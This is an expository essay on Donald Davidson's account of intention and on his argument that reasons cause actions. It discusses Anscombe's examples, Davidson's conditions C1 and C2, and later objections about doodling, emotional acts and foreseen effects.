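# Davidson's Account of Intention: Having an Intention, Forming One, and Acting for a Reason

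## Three uses of "intention", and the view that reasons are not causes

Donald Davidson (1917–2003) was an American philosopher whose account of intention belongs to the philosophy of action, which asks what separates the things people do from the things that merely happen to them. Tripping on a rug happens to a person, while crossing the room to straighten it is something she does for a reason. In a 1963 paper, Davidson argued that such reasons cause the actions they explain. He also held there that "the intention" behind an act does not refer to anything beyond the person's wants, beliefs and deeds. By 1974 he had given up the second claim but kept the first. The change raised questions that philosophers still dispute, including what an intention is and whether a person can have one she never formed.

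Much of the vocabulary of the debate comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), which begins with three ways in which people speak of intention. Suppose a woman says at breakfast, "I'm going to paint the fence this afternoon." She is expressing an intention to do something later. When she paints the fence that afternoon, on purpose, she is acting intentionally. She is also painting it with the intention of selling the house, which is her further aim. The three do not always occur together. Rain may keep her indoors, so that she has the intention but never paints, or she may paint the fence with no further aim, just because she feels like it.

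Anscombe thought it implausible that the word "intention" is simply ambiguous, as "bank" is. If she is right, something must unite its three uses. Kieran Setiya, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), calls finding that unity the principal task of the philosophy of intention. The usual approach is to pick one use and explain the others by it. One could start with intending as a state of mind and count an action as intentional when it stands in the right relation to that state, or one could start with action. Davidson tried both. In the introduction to his collected papers, *Essays on Actions and Events*, Davidson (2001) says that he at first took acting with an intention to be the most basic use and supposed that intending would be easy to understand once he understood the others. Intending turned out to be the hardest, and he came to think the others depend on it.

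### Anscombe's question "Why?"

Wiseman, in *The Intended and Unintended Consequences of Intention*, counts 46 of the 52 sections of Anscombe's *Intention* as concerned with what distinguishes intentional actions from the rest. Anscombe's answer is that intentional actions are those to which the question "Why?" applies in the sense where a positive answer gives a reason for acting. She saw that this risked circularity, since nobody can pick out the right sense of "Why?" without some understanding of what a reason for acting is, so she worked through cases.

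Someone knocks a cup off a table and, when asked why, replies that a face at the window made him jump. Anscombe counted this reply as giving a "mental cause" and no reason. A killer who answers "He killed my father" does give a reason, she argued, because ideas of good and harm enter into his reply. Mentioning something earlier cannot be what distinguishes a cause from a reason, since both replies do so. She admitted that the line is sometimes blurred: "I put it down because he told me to" could give either a cause or a reason.

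The question does not apply if the person did not know that he was doing the thing, or learned of it only by observing himself. "No particular reason" is a good answer and leaves the act intentional. But if people never gave any other answer, there would be no such question to ask.

The same test applies to remarks about the future. "I am going to be sick" and "I am going to take a walk" have the same grammar. Sandis (2016) notes in *Anscombe's Intentions* that Anscombe did not think it illuminating to be told that the first is a prediction and the second an expression of intention. She looked instead at the justification a speaker could offer, which is evidence in the first case and a reason for walking in the second.

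### One action under many descriptions

A man may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that the plank belongs to Smith. Sawing the plank and sawing Smith's plank are one action with several true descriptions, and he knows of it under only some of them. This is why Davidson uses the phrase "under a description" throughout his writing on action.

Anscombe's best-known example is a man pumping water to fill the cistern that supplies a house's drinking water. Someone has contaminated the source with a poison whose effects go unnoticed until it is too late for a cure. The leaders of a great state, who are exterminating the Jews, live in the house. The poisoner has told the man all this and said he hopes better people will take power and govern well once the leaders are dead. The man at the pump is moving his arm, working the pump, replenishing the water supply and poisoning the household.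 He is also contracting muscles whose Latin names only doctors know, casting a shadow on a rockery and making the pump click out a rhythm.

If someone asks why he is moving his arm, he will say that he is working the pump. If asked why he is doing that, he will say that he is getting water to the house, and so on until he reaches the poisoning. These answers put the first four descriptions in order. Each later description gives an intention in the action as the earlier ones describe it, and the last gives the intention with which he does the rest. If someone asks about the shadow, he may well reply that he had no idea he was making one. So he poisons the household intentionally and makes the face on the rockery unintentionally, though he performs only one action. The example also connects two of the three uses of "intention", because stating the intention with which he moves his arm gives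 a wider description under which his action is intentional.

Millgram (2026), in *The Intention of Intention*, points out that the chain stops short of the good government the plotters hope for. The man has no working idea of how the deaths would produce good government, so producing it is not one of the things he is doing.

The case is harder if the man knows about the poison but says that he didn't care about it and was only doing his job. Anscombe held that this reply is not one of the answers that mark an action as intentional, although she denied that a man can settle what he intends just by announcing it. Setiya, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, counts the same man as poisoning the household intentionally, without intending or wanting their deaths. Ordinary speech seems to allow either verdict. The choice matters because, on Setiya's verdict, a person can do something intentionally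 without intending to do it.

Anscombe argued against the natural view that the pumping is intentional because some extra item, an act of will or a state of mind, accompanies the movement. On Millgram's rough reconstruction, if the intention is added to a bare movement, it has to select the description under which the movement is intentional. But if it comes from outside, nothing ties it to the movement, and it could select any description at all. A cook's chopping of vegetables might be intentional as part of the journey to work, which is absurd. Millgram concedes that this has not persuaded many philosophers. The obvious reply is that a state of mind that guides a movement has to fit that movement, so it cannot have just any content. This reply looks sound against the argument taken alone. Millgram thinks Anscombe's real case is that the order brought out by the "Why?" questions already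 is the intention, as the form of the action, so an added state is unnecessary.

Older summaries often credit Anscombe with the theory that intentional action comes first and explains the other two uses. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* describes her as "taking the notion of intentional action as prior". Several recent readers disagree. Wiseman thinks she is describing how people use three kinds of statement, not building a theory of action. Millgram thinks she emphasizes action because of the order in which she investigates the three uses, and that she rules none of them out. Anscombe's table of contents gives them some support, since section 50 returns to intention for the future and applies to it what she has said about present action.

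Davidson's list also differs slightly from Anscombe's. Moran and Stone, in *Anscombe on the Expression of Intention*, stress that her first heading is the expression of an intention, as when someone says "I'm going for a walk". Davidson replaced this kind of remark with intending itself, something in a person's mind, which he then had to explain.

### States and events

An event happens at a time or over a stretch of time, as when a plate breaks, a driver notices his turning, or a couple marry. A state is a condition that lasts for a while, as when the plate has a crack, the driver believes the turning is near, or the couple are married. We can ask when an event happened and how long a state has lasted. A state often begins with an event. In Davidson's example, a desire to eat a melon may start when a person sees one.

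Having an intention is a state. The woman's intention to paint the fence lasts from breakfast until she has painted it or dropped the idea, including the hours when she is thinking about something else. Forming an intention is an event, as when she weighs the fence against the garden and decides on the fence.

Does having an intention always begin with forming one? People get married only by doing something, but they can have a cold without having done anything to acquire it, and often cannot say when it began. If all intentions are like marriages in this respect, every intention goes back to a decision, but if some are like colds, a person can have an intention without having formed it. Some change must still have left her with the intention. Davidson calls any such change, whether or not it involves a decision or is noticed, "coming to have an intention".

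### The view that reasons are not causes

When Davidson took up the subject, the prevailing view among English-speaking philosophers was that giving a person's reason for an action does not name a cause of it. On this view, a reason makes an act intelligible by redescribing it and placing it in a setting of aims, rules and conventions. Handing over an envelope, for example, turns out to be repaying a debt. A cause seems to explain something different. Someone who learns which nerves fired before the hand moved knows how the movement came about, but not what it was for.

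Davidson traced another argument to Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Blue and Brown Books*, which circulated widely from the mid-1930s but were not published until 1958. According to this argument, causal claims rest on general laws, which people learn by induction from repeated instances. But a person who gives her own reason for acting usually doesn't rely on induction. The woman painting the fence does not need to review past cases to know why she is painting it. The argument concludes that she is not reporting a causal connection when she gives her reason.

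Other philosophers argued in different ways that reasons are not causes. Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind*, analysed boasting from vanity as conduct that fits a pattern, in which the boaster does whatever he thinks will win admiration whenever he sees a chance. On that analysis, we need not look for a separate inner episode that sets off the boast. A. I. Melden and Anthony Kenny argued that a reason is too closely connected logically to the action it explains to be its cause. Stuart Hampshire thought philosophers ought to find the connection between reasons and actions mysterious, and he rejected Aristotle's attempt to explain it by treating wanting as a causal factor. Anscombe wrote that "a motive is not a cause at all."

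The example of the startled man and the cup supports part of this view. An event in someone's mind can cause a movement without giving a reason for it, so being a reason must involve more than being a cause. But a reason might still be a cause as well, as a few philosophers already thought. C. J. Ducasse defended a causal view in 1926, and in December 1961 Carl Hempel argued in a presidential address to the American Philosophical Association that explanation by reasons has the same general logical character as explanation elsewhere. Davidson later admitted, with some embarrassment, that his own paper had mentioned neither of them. He wrote that Hempel had been swimming against a strong "neo-Wittgensteinian current of small red books".

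### Davidson's route to the subject

Davidson came to the philosophy of action by an unusual route, through decision theory. He had written his Harvard dissertation on Plato and, according to Lepore and Ludwig's *Davidson*, had no philosophical project of his own when he arrived at Stanford in 1951. There he began working with Patrick Suppes and J. J. C. McKinsey on decision theory, which represents a person's choices as the result of both how much she values the possible outcomes and how likely she thinks they are. He and Suppes ran experiments with Sidney Siegel to test whether people actually choose this way, drawing on a method Frank Ramsey had worked out in 1926 for measuring both quantities without assuming either in advance. Their book *Decision Making* followed in 1957.

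Davidson grew sceptical about what the experiments showed. A subject who chose between A and B, and then between B and C, might not see B as the same option both times, so an apparent failure of the theory could always be explained another way. But the work had accustomed Davidson to explaining a choice by a belief and a desire together, and the 1963 paper explains action by a similar pair.

Davidson was also influenced by his student Daniel Bennett, who spent a year in England with Anscombe and Hampshire and came back to write a dissertation on action. Davidson nominally supervised the dissertation, but by his own account it opened his eyes to what was going on in Oxford. Reading it, he came to think that explanation by reasons, despite its special features, can also be causal. Mary Mothersill then invited him to speak at the American Philosophical Association's 1963 meeting, where he presented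 "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" in a symposium on action.

Davidson developed the account in three later essays. He published "How is Weakness of the Will Possible?" in 1970, having read a draft in 1967, and "Freedom to Act" in 1973. He read "Intending" twice in 1974, at Chapel Hill in October and in Jerusalem in December, and published it in 1978. Hampshire, one of the philosophers he had set out to refute in 1963, gave the reply in Jerusalem.

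## 1963: an intentional action as one done for a reason

Davidson begins "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" by asking how an agent's reason for acting is related to the action it explains. He calls explanations that give the agent's reason rationalizations, without implying that the reason is a false excuse. He works out what such a reason consists of, and then argues that it causes the action. We can set out his account of what a reason consists of without the argument about causes, and it already implies a view of what it is to act intentionally.

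### Building the primary reason

Saying that a particular action appealed to someone explains very little about why he did it. Davidson thinks we have to learn what about the action appealed to him, which might be a feature or a consequence that he wanted, enjoyed or thought was his duty. So whenever someone acts for a reason, he has a pro attitude towards actions of a certain kind, and he believes that his action is of that kind. Davidson also allows him to notice, perceive or remember this instead of believing it.

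Davidson's "pro attitudes" include urges, moral views, aesthetic principles, economic prejudices and social conventions, so far as these are attitudes of the agent towards some kind of action. They can be as lasting as a lifelong love of children or as brief as a passing fancy. An agent can have a pro attitude towards an action without thinking it worth doing. Davidson's example is a man who has a yen all his life to drink a can of paint but never believes it worthwhile, even at the moment he gives in.

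Davidson calls the attitude and the belief together the primary reason. People seldom state both. A sailor who says he is easing the jib because that will stop the mainsail from backing need not add that he wants to stop it. Sometimes people state neither, but we can work out both. If a man left a cocktail party from claustrophobia, he wanted to escape what he feared and believed that leaving would let him. From "He cheated his son out of greed" we learn only that there was a primary reason and roughly what sort it was. Davidson holds that we understand how any reason rationalizes an action if and only if we can see in outline how to construct a primary reason. He applies this to Ryle's account of boasting from vanity. Whether or not Ryle's analysis is right, the boaster must have wanted admiration and believed that boasting would win it.

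### The switch and the prowler

Davidson describes coming home, flipping a switch, turning on the light and illuminating the room. Without knowing it, he also alerts a prowler that he is home. He counts this as one action with four descriptions. He wanted to turn on the light, and this was his reason for flipping the switch but not for alerting the prowler.

This creates a logical puzzle. If flipping the switch and alerting the prowler are the same action, whatever is true of one ought to be true of the other, just as Mark Twain's height has to be Samuel Clemens's height. But "His reason for flipping the switch was that he wanted to turn on the light" is true, and it becomes false if we replace "flipping the switch" with "alerting the prowler". Davidson concludes that a reason rationalizes an action only as described in a certain way, and he writes this into a condition that he labels C1:

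**C1.** R is a primary reason why a person did A, under the description d, only if R consists of (i) a pro attitude of the person towards actions with some property, and (ii) the person's belief that A, under the description d, has that property.

In the example, d is "flipping the switch" and the property is turning on the light. If d is instead "alerting the prowler", the condition fails because the man has no beliefs about a prowler.

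C1 is an "only if" claim, so it gives a necessary condition. A person can have a suitable attitude and belief and still act for some other reason, so Davidson adds a second condition, C2, that the primary reason causes the action. Speaks (2004) emphasizes in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* that Davidson does not claim C1 and C2 are together sufficient for acting intentionally.

Some cases are harder to fit to C1 than the prowler. In *Intention*, a chapter in a companion to Davidson's work, Luca Ferrero asks what happens when the action fails. If the bulb has burnt out, the man flips the switch intentionally but does not illuminate the room. If the switch is stuck, he does not even flip it, and no description that figures in his reason is true of what he did. Yet he seems to have done something intentionally, and Ferrero suggests that he intentionally moved his finger. In "Agency"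 (1971), Davidson called such movements primitive actions, meaning actions that a person does not do by doing something else. Ferrero's suggestion works only if the man's primary reason includes or implies a description of the finger movement, and Davidson never says that it does.

In "Agency," Davidson also gives an example that separates him from Anscombe, who held that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing it. A man pressing hard as he writes may be intentionally making ten carbon copies while knowing only that he is trying to, not that he is succeeding. Davidson still required the man to know what he is doing under some description, though not necessarily as making ten copies.

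### What a want is a want for

In C1, the attitude is towards actions with some property, so towards a kind of action. Davidson thinks this is true even of "I wanted to turn on the light", though its similarity to "I turned on the light" makes both sentences seem to be about the same single act. The man turned on the light at a precise moment and in a particular way, for example with one finger and a little too hard. His want did not specify any of these details. An indefinitely large number of possible acts would have satisfied it equally well, so none of them can be singled out as the one he wanted.

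Davidson also gives a logical argument. If "I wanted to turn on the light" referred to the same event as "I turned on the light", and in the same way, it could be true only if that event had occurred, so the first sentence would entail the second. It does not, since people often want to do things they never do. The particular act comes into the primary reason only through the belief, which is about this flipping of this switch.

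A want for an object can serve as a primary reason only when restated as a want to perform some kind of action. "I want that gold watch in the window" explains why someone went into the shop only because it suggests that she wanted to buy the watch.

### "For no reason"

Davidson connects "intentional" with "done for a reason" in a passing remark, on page 6 of the essay as reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events*. Because wanting to turn on the light does not entail turning it on, we can cite the want as a reason for the act. This reason explains little, but it shows that the act was intentional and suggests that the person was not, for example, doing his duty. Davidson then proposes to use "wanting" broadly, for all pro attitudes. On this usage, a person who does something intentionally always wants to do it. So if he says that he did it "for no reason", he can only mean that he had no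 reason beyond wanting to do it.

Davidson says that his argument does not depend on this point. He includes it because it "defends the possibility" of defining acting intentionally as acting for a reason. The point removes one objection to the definition, that people do things on purpose for no reason, but Davidson does not assert that the definition is correct. Later readers have usually stated his view more firmly. Speaks attributes to him the claim that a person does something intentionally if and only if she does it for a reason. Similarly, in the introduction to his collected essays, Davidson reports having argued in 1963 that acting intentionally is just acting with some intention.

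### The intention with which James went to church

Anyone who knows the primary reason for an action also knows an intention with which the agent did it. If a traveller turns left at the fork because she wants to get to Katmandu, her intention in turning left is to get to Katmandu. But someone who knows the intention may not know the full primary reason. If James goes to church with the intention of pleasing his mother, he must have some pro attitude towards pleasing her, but we cannot tell from his intention alone whether he enjoys it, thinks it right or feels obliged.

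Davidson held that the phrase "the intention with which James went to church" does not refer to a thing, a state, a disposition or an event, although it has the same form as "the coat in which James went to church", which refers to a coat. He called the phrase syncategorematic, a logician's term for an expression that has meaning only as part of a longer one. "Sake" is a familiar example. In "James went to church for his mother's sake", the word does not refer to something his mother has.

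The phrase "with the intention of" gives a new and fuller description of what James did. "James went to church" and "James went to church with the intention of pleasing his mother" describe the same trip, but the second also reveals something of his reason. Davidson compares this to someone who is asked why he is bobbing around and answers, "I'm exercising." The answer explains the bobbing by redescribing it. For such a description to be true, only the agent, the action, an attitude and a belief need to exist, suitably related. The theory therefore does not need acts of will or a separate state of intending.

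### The plane marked "London"

In "Intending", where he withdrew the syncategorematic thesis, Davidson first restates the early account with clarifying examples. One of them shows that stating a person's reason differs from stating his intention, even when both concern the same act.

A man boards a plane marked "London", meaning to fly to England. We can say:

- *Reason:* He boarded the plane marked "London" because he wanted to board a plane headed for London, England, and believed that this was one.
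- *Intention:* In boarding the plane marked "London", his intention was to get on one that was going to England.

The statement of the man's reason for boarding the plane marked "London" entails the statement of his intention, but not the other way around, since the intention, as with James, leaves open which pro attitude he had. The two statements also differ in which descriptions of the act they allow. The plane was in fact going to London, Ontario. It is still true that in boarding a plane headed for Ontario, he intended to board one headed for England. But it is false that his desire to reach England and his belief about the plane were his reason for boarding a plane headed for Ontario, because they do not make the act, described that way, reasonable from his point of view. A statement of a person's reason must describe the act in a way that shows why it seemed reasonable to him, while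 a statement of intention can use any true description of the act. Still, whenever the statement of intention is true, the agent had a reason for the act under some description.

### Sage in the stew

Davidson explains what "reasonable" means here by treating the attitude and the belief as premises of an argument. Suppose a cook adds sage to a stew with the intention of improving its taste. Her belief directly supplies the premise that adding sage to the stew will improve its taste.

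It is harder to find the premise that her desire supplies. "I improve the taste of the stew" states what she wants to be true, but nothing of interest follows from it together with the belief. "I want to improve the taste of the stew" describes her desire, and Davidson is looking for the form in which she could reason *from* the desire. He settles on an evaluative sentence, "It is desirable to improve the taste of the stew." The argument then runs:

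1. Any act of mine that improves the taste of the stew has something desirable about it.
2. Adding sage will improve the taste of the stew.
3. So adding sage has something desirable about it.

The cook need not go through these steps. Davidson claims only that she has attitudes and beliefs from which she could have reasoned this way, had she been aware of them and had the time. In 1963 he disagreed with Anscombe about the role of such a syllogism. She followed Aristotle in treating it as a piece of practical reasoning, which ends in the judgement that an action is worth doing. For Davidson it belongs to the analysis of what a reason is, and its conclusion is only that there was, from the agent's point of view, something to be said for the action. He admits that this is a "somewhat anaemic" kind of justification.

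Davidson's evaluative premise needs more defence than he gives it. He observes that someone who honestly says "It is desirable that I stop smoking" must have some pro attitude towards stopping, and he generalizes that a value judgement, at least an implicit one, can express any pro attitude. He concedes that he has no short proof of this. The smoking example supports only the claim that anyone who makes a value judgement has a pro attitude, but he needs the claim that anyone who has a pro attitude makes a value judgement, at least implicitly. The man with the yen for paint makes that claim harder to defend. Davidson can say that the man finds drinking paint desirable in one respect and not worth doing overall, but it is not obvious that a yen has to involve even that much approval.

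### Doodling and other idle acts

Habits such as doodling on the phone or crossing and uncrossing one's legs test the claim that everything a person does intentionally she does for a reason, since people don't do these things by accident. By the argument about "for no reason", the doodler wanted to doodle and believed that she was doodling. That pair satisfies C1, but it fits poorly with the start of Davidson's paper, where he says that we explain an action by finding what appealed to the agent about it. "She wanted to doodle" technically meets this requirement because it names a kind of action, but it does not identify anything that appealed to her about doodling.

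In *Reasons, Desire and Intentional Actions* (2008), Maria Alvarez argues that a person's reason for acting is normally the apparent good in what they want, not the want itself. She draws on Anscombe's view that whoever wants a thing sees some good in it. Suppose she sells her car to save money. Her reason for selling it is that doing so will save money, which is also her reason for wanting to sell it. Her wanting to sell it is not a further reason for the sale.

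Alvarez thinks that people who can say only that they acted "because I wanted to" may mean several things. They may be telling the questioner to mind his own business. A man who returns stolen property "because he wanted to" may mean that nobody forced him, or that he had no ulterior motive. He may also mean that he just felt like it, and in that case, Alvarez says, he did not act for a reason, although there is a reason why he acted. The hardest case for her is one in which you see a thread on the jacket of the person in front of you at a lecture, and the urge to remove it becomes so distracting that you finally do so in order to concentrate. Here the want itself seems to be your reason, but she argues that even this is not quite right.

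Alvarez regards the dispute about doodling as largely a matter of definition. If "intentionally" means knowingly and voluntarily, people doodle intentionally and for no reason, so Davidson's proposed definition fails. If it means "for a reason", doodling is voluntary but not intentional. She adopts the second meaning, which makes the definition true by stipulation. Davidson wanted more than this, since he was trying to show that doing something "for no reason" is still acting for a reason. He succeeds only if a bare want counts as a reason, which it does if a reason is whatever attitude explains the act, but not if a reason must be something the agent could cite in the act's favour.

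### Acts done from emotion

Emotional acts are a more serious problem for the definition, because they can be dramatic and clearly purposeful. Rosalind Hursthouse (1991) collected examples that she called "arational", such as rumpling someone's hair out of love, gouging holes in a photograph out of hatred, kicking a door in anger, and rolling around in a dead wife's clothes out of grief. She argued that in most such cases the agent acts intentionally but not for a reason, and would not have acted without the emotion. On her view, the agent has a desire but lacks the belief that the act will achieve something he values. She considered whether he might believe that the act would express the emotion or bring pleasure, but pointed out that people often do such things without either thought.

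Michael Smith replied in 1998 with a much simpler desire and belief. The widower wants to roll around in the clothes and believes that he can do so by doing just what he is doing. This explanation follows Davidson's treatment of acting "for no reason". It also satisfies C1, which requires a belief that the act has the desired property, not that it is a means to something else. Smith himself found the explanation "distinctly unsatisfying", since it leaves us wondering why anyone would want such a thing. He therefore added that the man is in the grip of grief, which disposes people to have desires like this one.

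Peter Goldie doubted that grief or hatred directly makes such desires intelligible. If Jane scratches the eyes out of Joan's photograph, he suggested, her hatred makes sense of a desire to scratch out Joan's own eyes. She is too civilized to do that, so she only wishes it, and imagines the wish fulfilled as she attacks the picture. Scarantino and Nielsen (2015), in *Voodoo dolls and angry lions*, object that Jane could imagine this and leave the photograph alone. They also note that Goldie does not extend his account to kicking a table in anger, where there is no symbolic victim, and instead accepts something like Hursthouse's explanation.

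Scarantino and Nielsen also reject Smith's belief-desire pair. On their view, an emotion is a tendency to act that takes priority over the person's other concerns, and it can cause an action without first producing a desire and a belief. Some arational acts pursue the emotion's own goal, while others redirect the emotion, much as an animal may turn to irrelevant behaviour when its motives conflict. Scarantino and Nielsen argue that an action caused by an ordinary belief and desire would lack the features that make these acts emotional.

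Davidson could accept much of this. His list of pro attitudes already contains urges and promptings, and he needs a belief and a pro attitude only to explain why the man's kick is intentional. He can explain separately what makes it an angry kick. But if Scarantino and Nielsen are right that the emotion can cause the act without such a pair playing any part, the kick is intentional but has no primary reason, and the definition is false. Broadening "pro attitude" to include anger itself would save the definition but leave it with very little content.

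### Effects foreseen but not wanted

Ferrero describes an electrician who flips a switch to show that a circuit works. A dim light would serve her purpose, but the bulb is bright, and she knows that it will light the room, though she doesn't care whether it does. She flips the switch and turns on the light intentionally. Unlike the man who alerted the prowler, she expects the further effect, but she has no pro attitude towards it, so by C1 she has no primary reason for illuminating the room. If acting intentionally is acting for a reason, she does not illuminate it intentionally, although it would be odd to class this effect with the unsuspected alerting of a prowler. Davidson did not discuss foreseen effects in 1963.

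Anscombe's man at the pump seems to be a worse problem for Davidson's position. If he cares only about his pay, he has no pro attitude towards poisoning anyone, yet Setiya judges that he poisons people intentionally. Setiya cites Gilbert Harman (1976) and Michael Bratman (1987) for the general point that people can do intentionally what they merely foresee.

The best defence is to separate two claims that "an intentional action is one done for a reason" combines. The first is that if a person's action is intentional under some description, there is a description under which he did it for a reason. The second is that if his action is intentional under a given description, he had a reason for it under that same description. The example does not refute the first claim, because the man pumped the water for a reason, namely his pay, and the pumping and the poisoning are one action. The second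 claim is false if Setiya's judgement about the pump is correct. Someone who wants to keep it has to say that the man poisoned the household knowingly and is fully to blame, but did not do it intentionally. Setiya's own, less strict suggestion is that the core cases are those in which a person carries out an intention, and that others count as intentional because they are foreseen or desired consequences of these. He does not claim that every such consequence counts, and thinks the exact boundary is hard to draw. A follower of Davidson could say the same about reasons, but would then no longer have a definition.

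### Is a reason a fact or a state of mind?

The remaining objection concerns what sort of thing a reason is. If asked why he is getting on this plane, the man in the boarding queue will say, "It's going to London." His answer is about the plane, but for Davidson his reason is a pair of mental states. Jonathan Dancy argued against this view at length in *Practical Reality* (2000). Alvarez, in *Reasons for action, acting for reasons, and rationality* (2018), defends "Factualism", the view that all reasons are facts, against "Psychologism", the view that they are mental states or facts about mental states.

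Glock (2014), in *Reasons for Action*, traces the objection to Wittgenstein's circle. In the 1930s Friedrich Waismann, summarizing Wittgenstein's position, observed that a person can justify a calculation by citing the laws of arithmetic, but not by citing the fact that he was attending to them. His attending may have caused him to write the right figure, but it does not show that the figure is right. Glock argues that, in the same way, what the agent believes justifies his action, and the fact that he believes it does not.

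Sometimes a person acts on the fact that she believes something. A driver who believes that her brakes are failing slows down, and if asked why, she mentions the brakes. If the garage repeatedly finds nothing wrong and she still cannot shake off the belief, she may go to a doctor, and this time her reason is that she believes her brakes are failing. If every reason were a belief in the way Davidson's wording suggests, it would be hard to say how the two reasons differ.

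Davidson's answer is that your stepping on my toes neither explains nor justifies my stepping on yours unless I believe that you did it, and that this belief explains my act even if it is false. Likewise, the plane was not going to England, so there was no such fact for the man to act on, yet we understand why he boarded it. Glock allows for this by saying that people act in the light of facts as they see them. But what someone sees as a fact may not be one, and to say how he sees things is to say what he believes.

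Much of the disagreement comes from using "reason" for different things. Davidson's opening remark in 1963 was that a reason leads us to see something that the agent saw, or thought he saw, in his action. Alvarez and Glock use the word for the thing the agent saw, and Davidson uses it for the state of mind in which he saw it. Both have a place in Davidson's account. The cook's premises are about sage and stew, and Davidson explicitly refuses to make "she wants to improve the taste" one of them. Some recent commentators read him this way, so that what the agent believes or values rationalizes the act, and the event of his coming to believe or value it causes the act. Glock thinks this is closer to the truth but rightly points out that it gives up the claim that reasons themselves are causes. Davidson's slogan therefore has to go if "reason" means what speaks in favour of an act. C1 needs only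 a small change, since it can say what state a person must be in to act for a reason without identifying the reason with that state. Even Glock holds that explaining an action involves mentioning that the agent came to believe the fact, or supposed fact, on which she acted.

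## 1963: why the reason must also be the cause

By C1, a person's reason for an act is a pro attitude and a belief that fit the act. Such a reason may still have nothing to do with what he does. Davidson's example is a man who exercises, wants to lose weight and thinks that exercise will help. All of this can be true of a man who goes to the gym only to see his friends. He has a reason to exercise, and he exercises, but he doesn't exercise for that reason. If we say that he exercises *because* he wants to lose weight, we are adding something, and in the second half of *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* Davidson tries to say what it is. His answer is a further condition:

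**C2.** A primary reason for an action is its cause.

Davidson's opponents thought they could do without C2, since they held that a reason explains an act by justifying it. Davidson replies that this depends on what "justifying" means. If a reason justifies an act whenever the person has a suitable attitude and belief, then a man's desire to lose weight justifies his exercising even when he goes to see his friends, so the justification doesn't explain why he goes. If the person must also have acted because of the reason, the opponents are relying on the word "because", which they still need to explain.

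### Melden's driver

The opponents also held that a reason explains an act by giving it a new description and a place in a wider pattern. Davidson agrees but denies that this prevents reasons from being causes. We often redescribe an event by mentioning its cause, as when we call an injury a burn. A cause and its effect also form a pattern, and finding the cause is a familiar way to explain the effect. Anyone who thinks that reasons and actions form some other explanatory pattern still has to say what that pattern is.

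Davidson supports the point with an example from Melden's book *Free Action*, in which a driver raises his arm to signal a turn. Melden holds that the driver's intention explains the movement because it lets us see the movement as signalling. Davidson asks what pattern we are seeing. If it is the pattern of a person acting for a reason, Melden has assumed the relation that he needed to analyse. Perhaps the pattern is instead in the circumstances. The man is driving, he is coming to a turn, he knows that he ought to signal and how to do it, and he raises his arm. Perhaps anyone who raises his arm in these circumstances does signal. But this man might have been waving to a friend on the pavement, in which case he signalled without meaning to. We learn from the circumstances that he had a reason to raise his arm and that he raised it, but not that he raised it for that reason.

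### A challenge, not a proof

Davidson argues for C2 without claiming to have proved it. He writes that, "failing a satisfactory alternative", the best argument for a causal account is that it alone promises to explain the connection Hampshire had found mysterious. Queloz (2018), in *Davidsonian Causalism and Wittgensteinian Anti-Causalism*, classes this as an inference to the best explanation. Kietzmann (2022), in *Anscombe's and von Wright's non-causalist response to Davidson's challenge*, calls it "really no more than a challenge". That seems right, and it makes the opponents' task easier than it first looks. They need only find something else that separates the reason a person acts on from his other reasons, without having to show that reasons are never causes.

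Davidson's critics can even grant that a reason is always among the causes of the act. As Capraru points out in *Why are people often rational?*, this could be true without the causing being what makes it the person's reason. Davidson believed that reasons are always among the causes and that causing makes them the person's reasons. He also thought that the idea of a cause is part of the concept of acting for a reason. His challenge supports the claim that causing singles out the reason the person acted on, and it loses its force if something else could do so equally well.

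### Beliefs and wants are states, not events

The rest of Davidson's paper mostly answers five arguments that reasons cannot be causes. One is that causes are events, while beliefs and attitudes are states.

Davidson answers that we often name states as causes. A bridge collapses because of a structural defect, and a plane crashes on takeoff because the air is too hot. But a defect brings a bridge down only when something happens to it, so an opponent can still ask what event causes an action. Davidson thinks there is usually a closely related event, because states begin. When you anger me, for example, I start wanting to hurt your feelings. Melden had challenged causal theorists to find an event "common and peculiar" to all cases in which a driver signals, and suggested that it would have to be a feeling or experience. Davidson replies that the driver noticed his turn coming up. He thinks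 philosophers overlook such events because they look for something in the mind that the person notices, when the event they want is the noticing. He grants that no single kind of event precedes every signal, but the same is true of bridge failures. Sometimes a person cannot say why he acted just when he did. We are then like engineers who don't know what brought the bridge down but are sure that something did.

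In 1963 Davidson did not yet count intentions as things of any kind, so he included wants, beliefs and the events in which they begin among the causes of an action, but not intentions.

If the want is a state and the event is its onset, it is not obvious which of them C2 refers to. Kietzmann uses a distinction from Davidson's later work to settle this. A causal relation holds between two events, however we describe them, but a causal explanation may cite a lasting feature, as when we say that a sugar cube dissolved because it was soluble. Kietzmann reads C2 as a claim about explanation. On his reading, a want is like solubility, and citing it commits us to there being some event, connected with the want, that caused the act. Queloz similarly proposes that reasons are not causes, but that explaining an act by the person's reason is still causal explanation. Glock also notes that someone can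 deny that reasons are causes and still hold that such explanations refer to causes. This weaker claim has the advantage of being compatible with Glock and Alvarez's view that reasons are facts.

### The logical connection, and sugar in water

Melden also argued that a cause must be "logically distinct from the alleged effect", and that a reason is not logically distinct from the action. In *Free Action* he applied this to desire. If a desire were an inner event that causes behaviour, we should be able to describe it without mentioning anything else, but nobody can describe a desire without mentioning what it is a desire for.

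Davidson answers that whether one event causes another does not depend on how we describe them. Suppose that A caused B. Then "the cause of B" describes A, and "The cause of B caused B" is true by logic alone, yet A still caused B. He adds that the supposed logical link is hard to find in actual cases. The man's want is a want to turn on the light and his act is flipping the switch, and neither description entails the other. Melden himself agrees that a man can want food and do nothing to get it, because someone has tied him up or his doctor has told him to fast. We have to mention food to describe his desire, but it does not follow that he gets any or tries to. Melden needs a logical link between the desire and an actual act, but he has found one only between the desire and its object.

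Davidson then supposes, for the sake of argument, that the link between reason and action is a logical one, as Melden holds. Suppose that "he wanted to turn on the light" simply meant that he would do anything he believed would turn it on. His want and his belief about the switch would then entail that he flipped it, just as "It's water-soluble and was placed in water" entails "It dissolved". The explanation would still be informative, because the description of the cause entails the description of the effect but not the reverse. Moreover, "Placing it in water caused it to dissolve" does not entail that the thing is soluble, so mentioning solubility adds a little information. We would learn more from a chemist who cited the crystal structure, whose connection with dissolving we know only through experiment.

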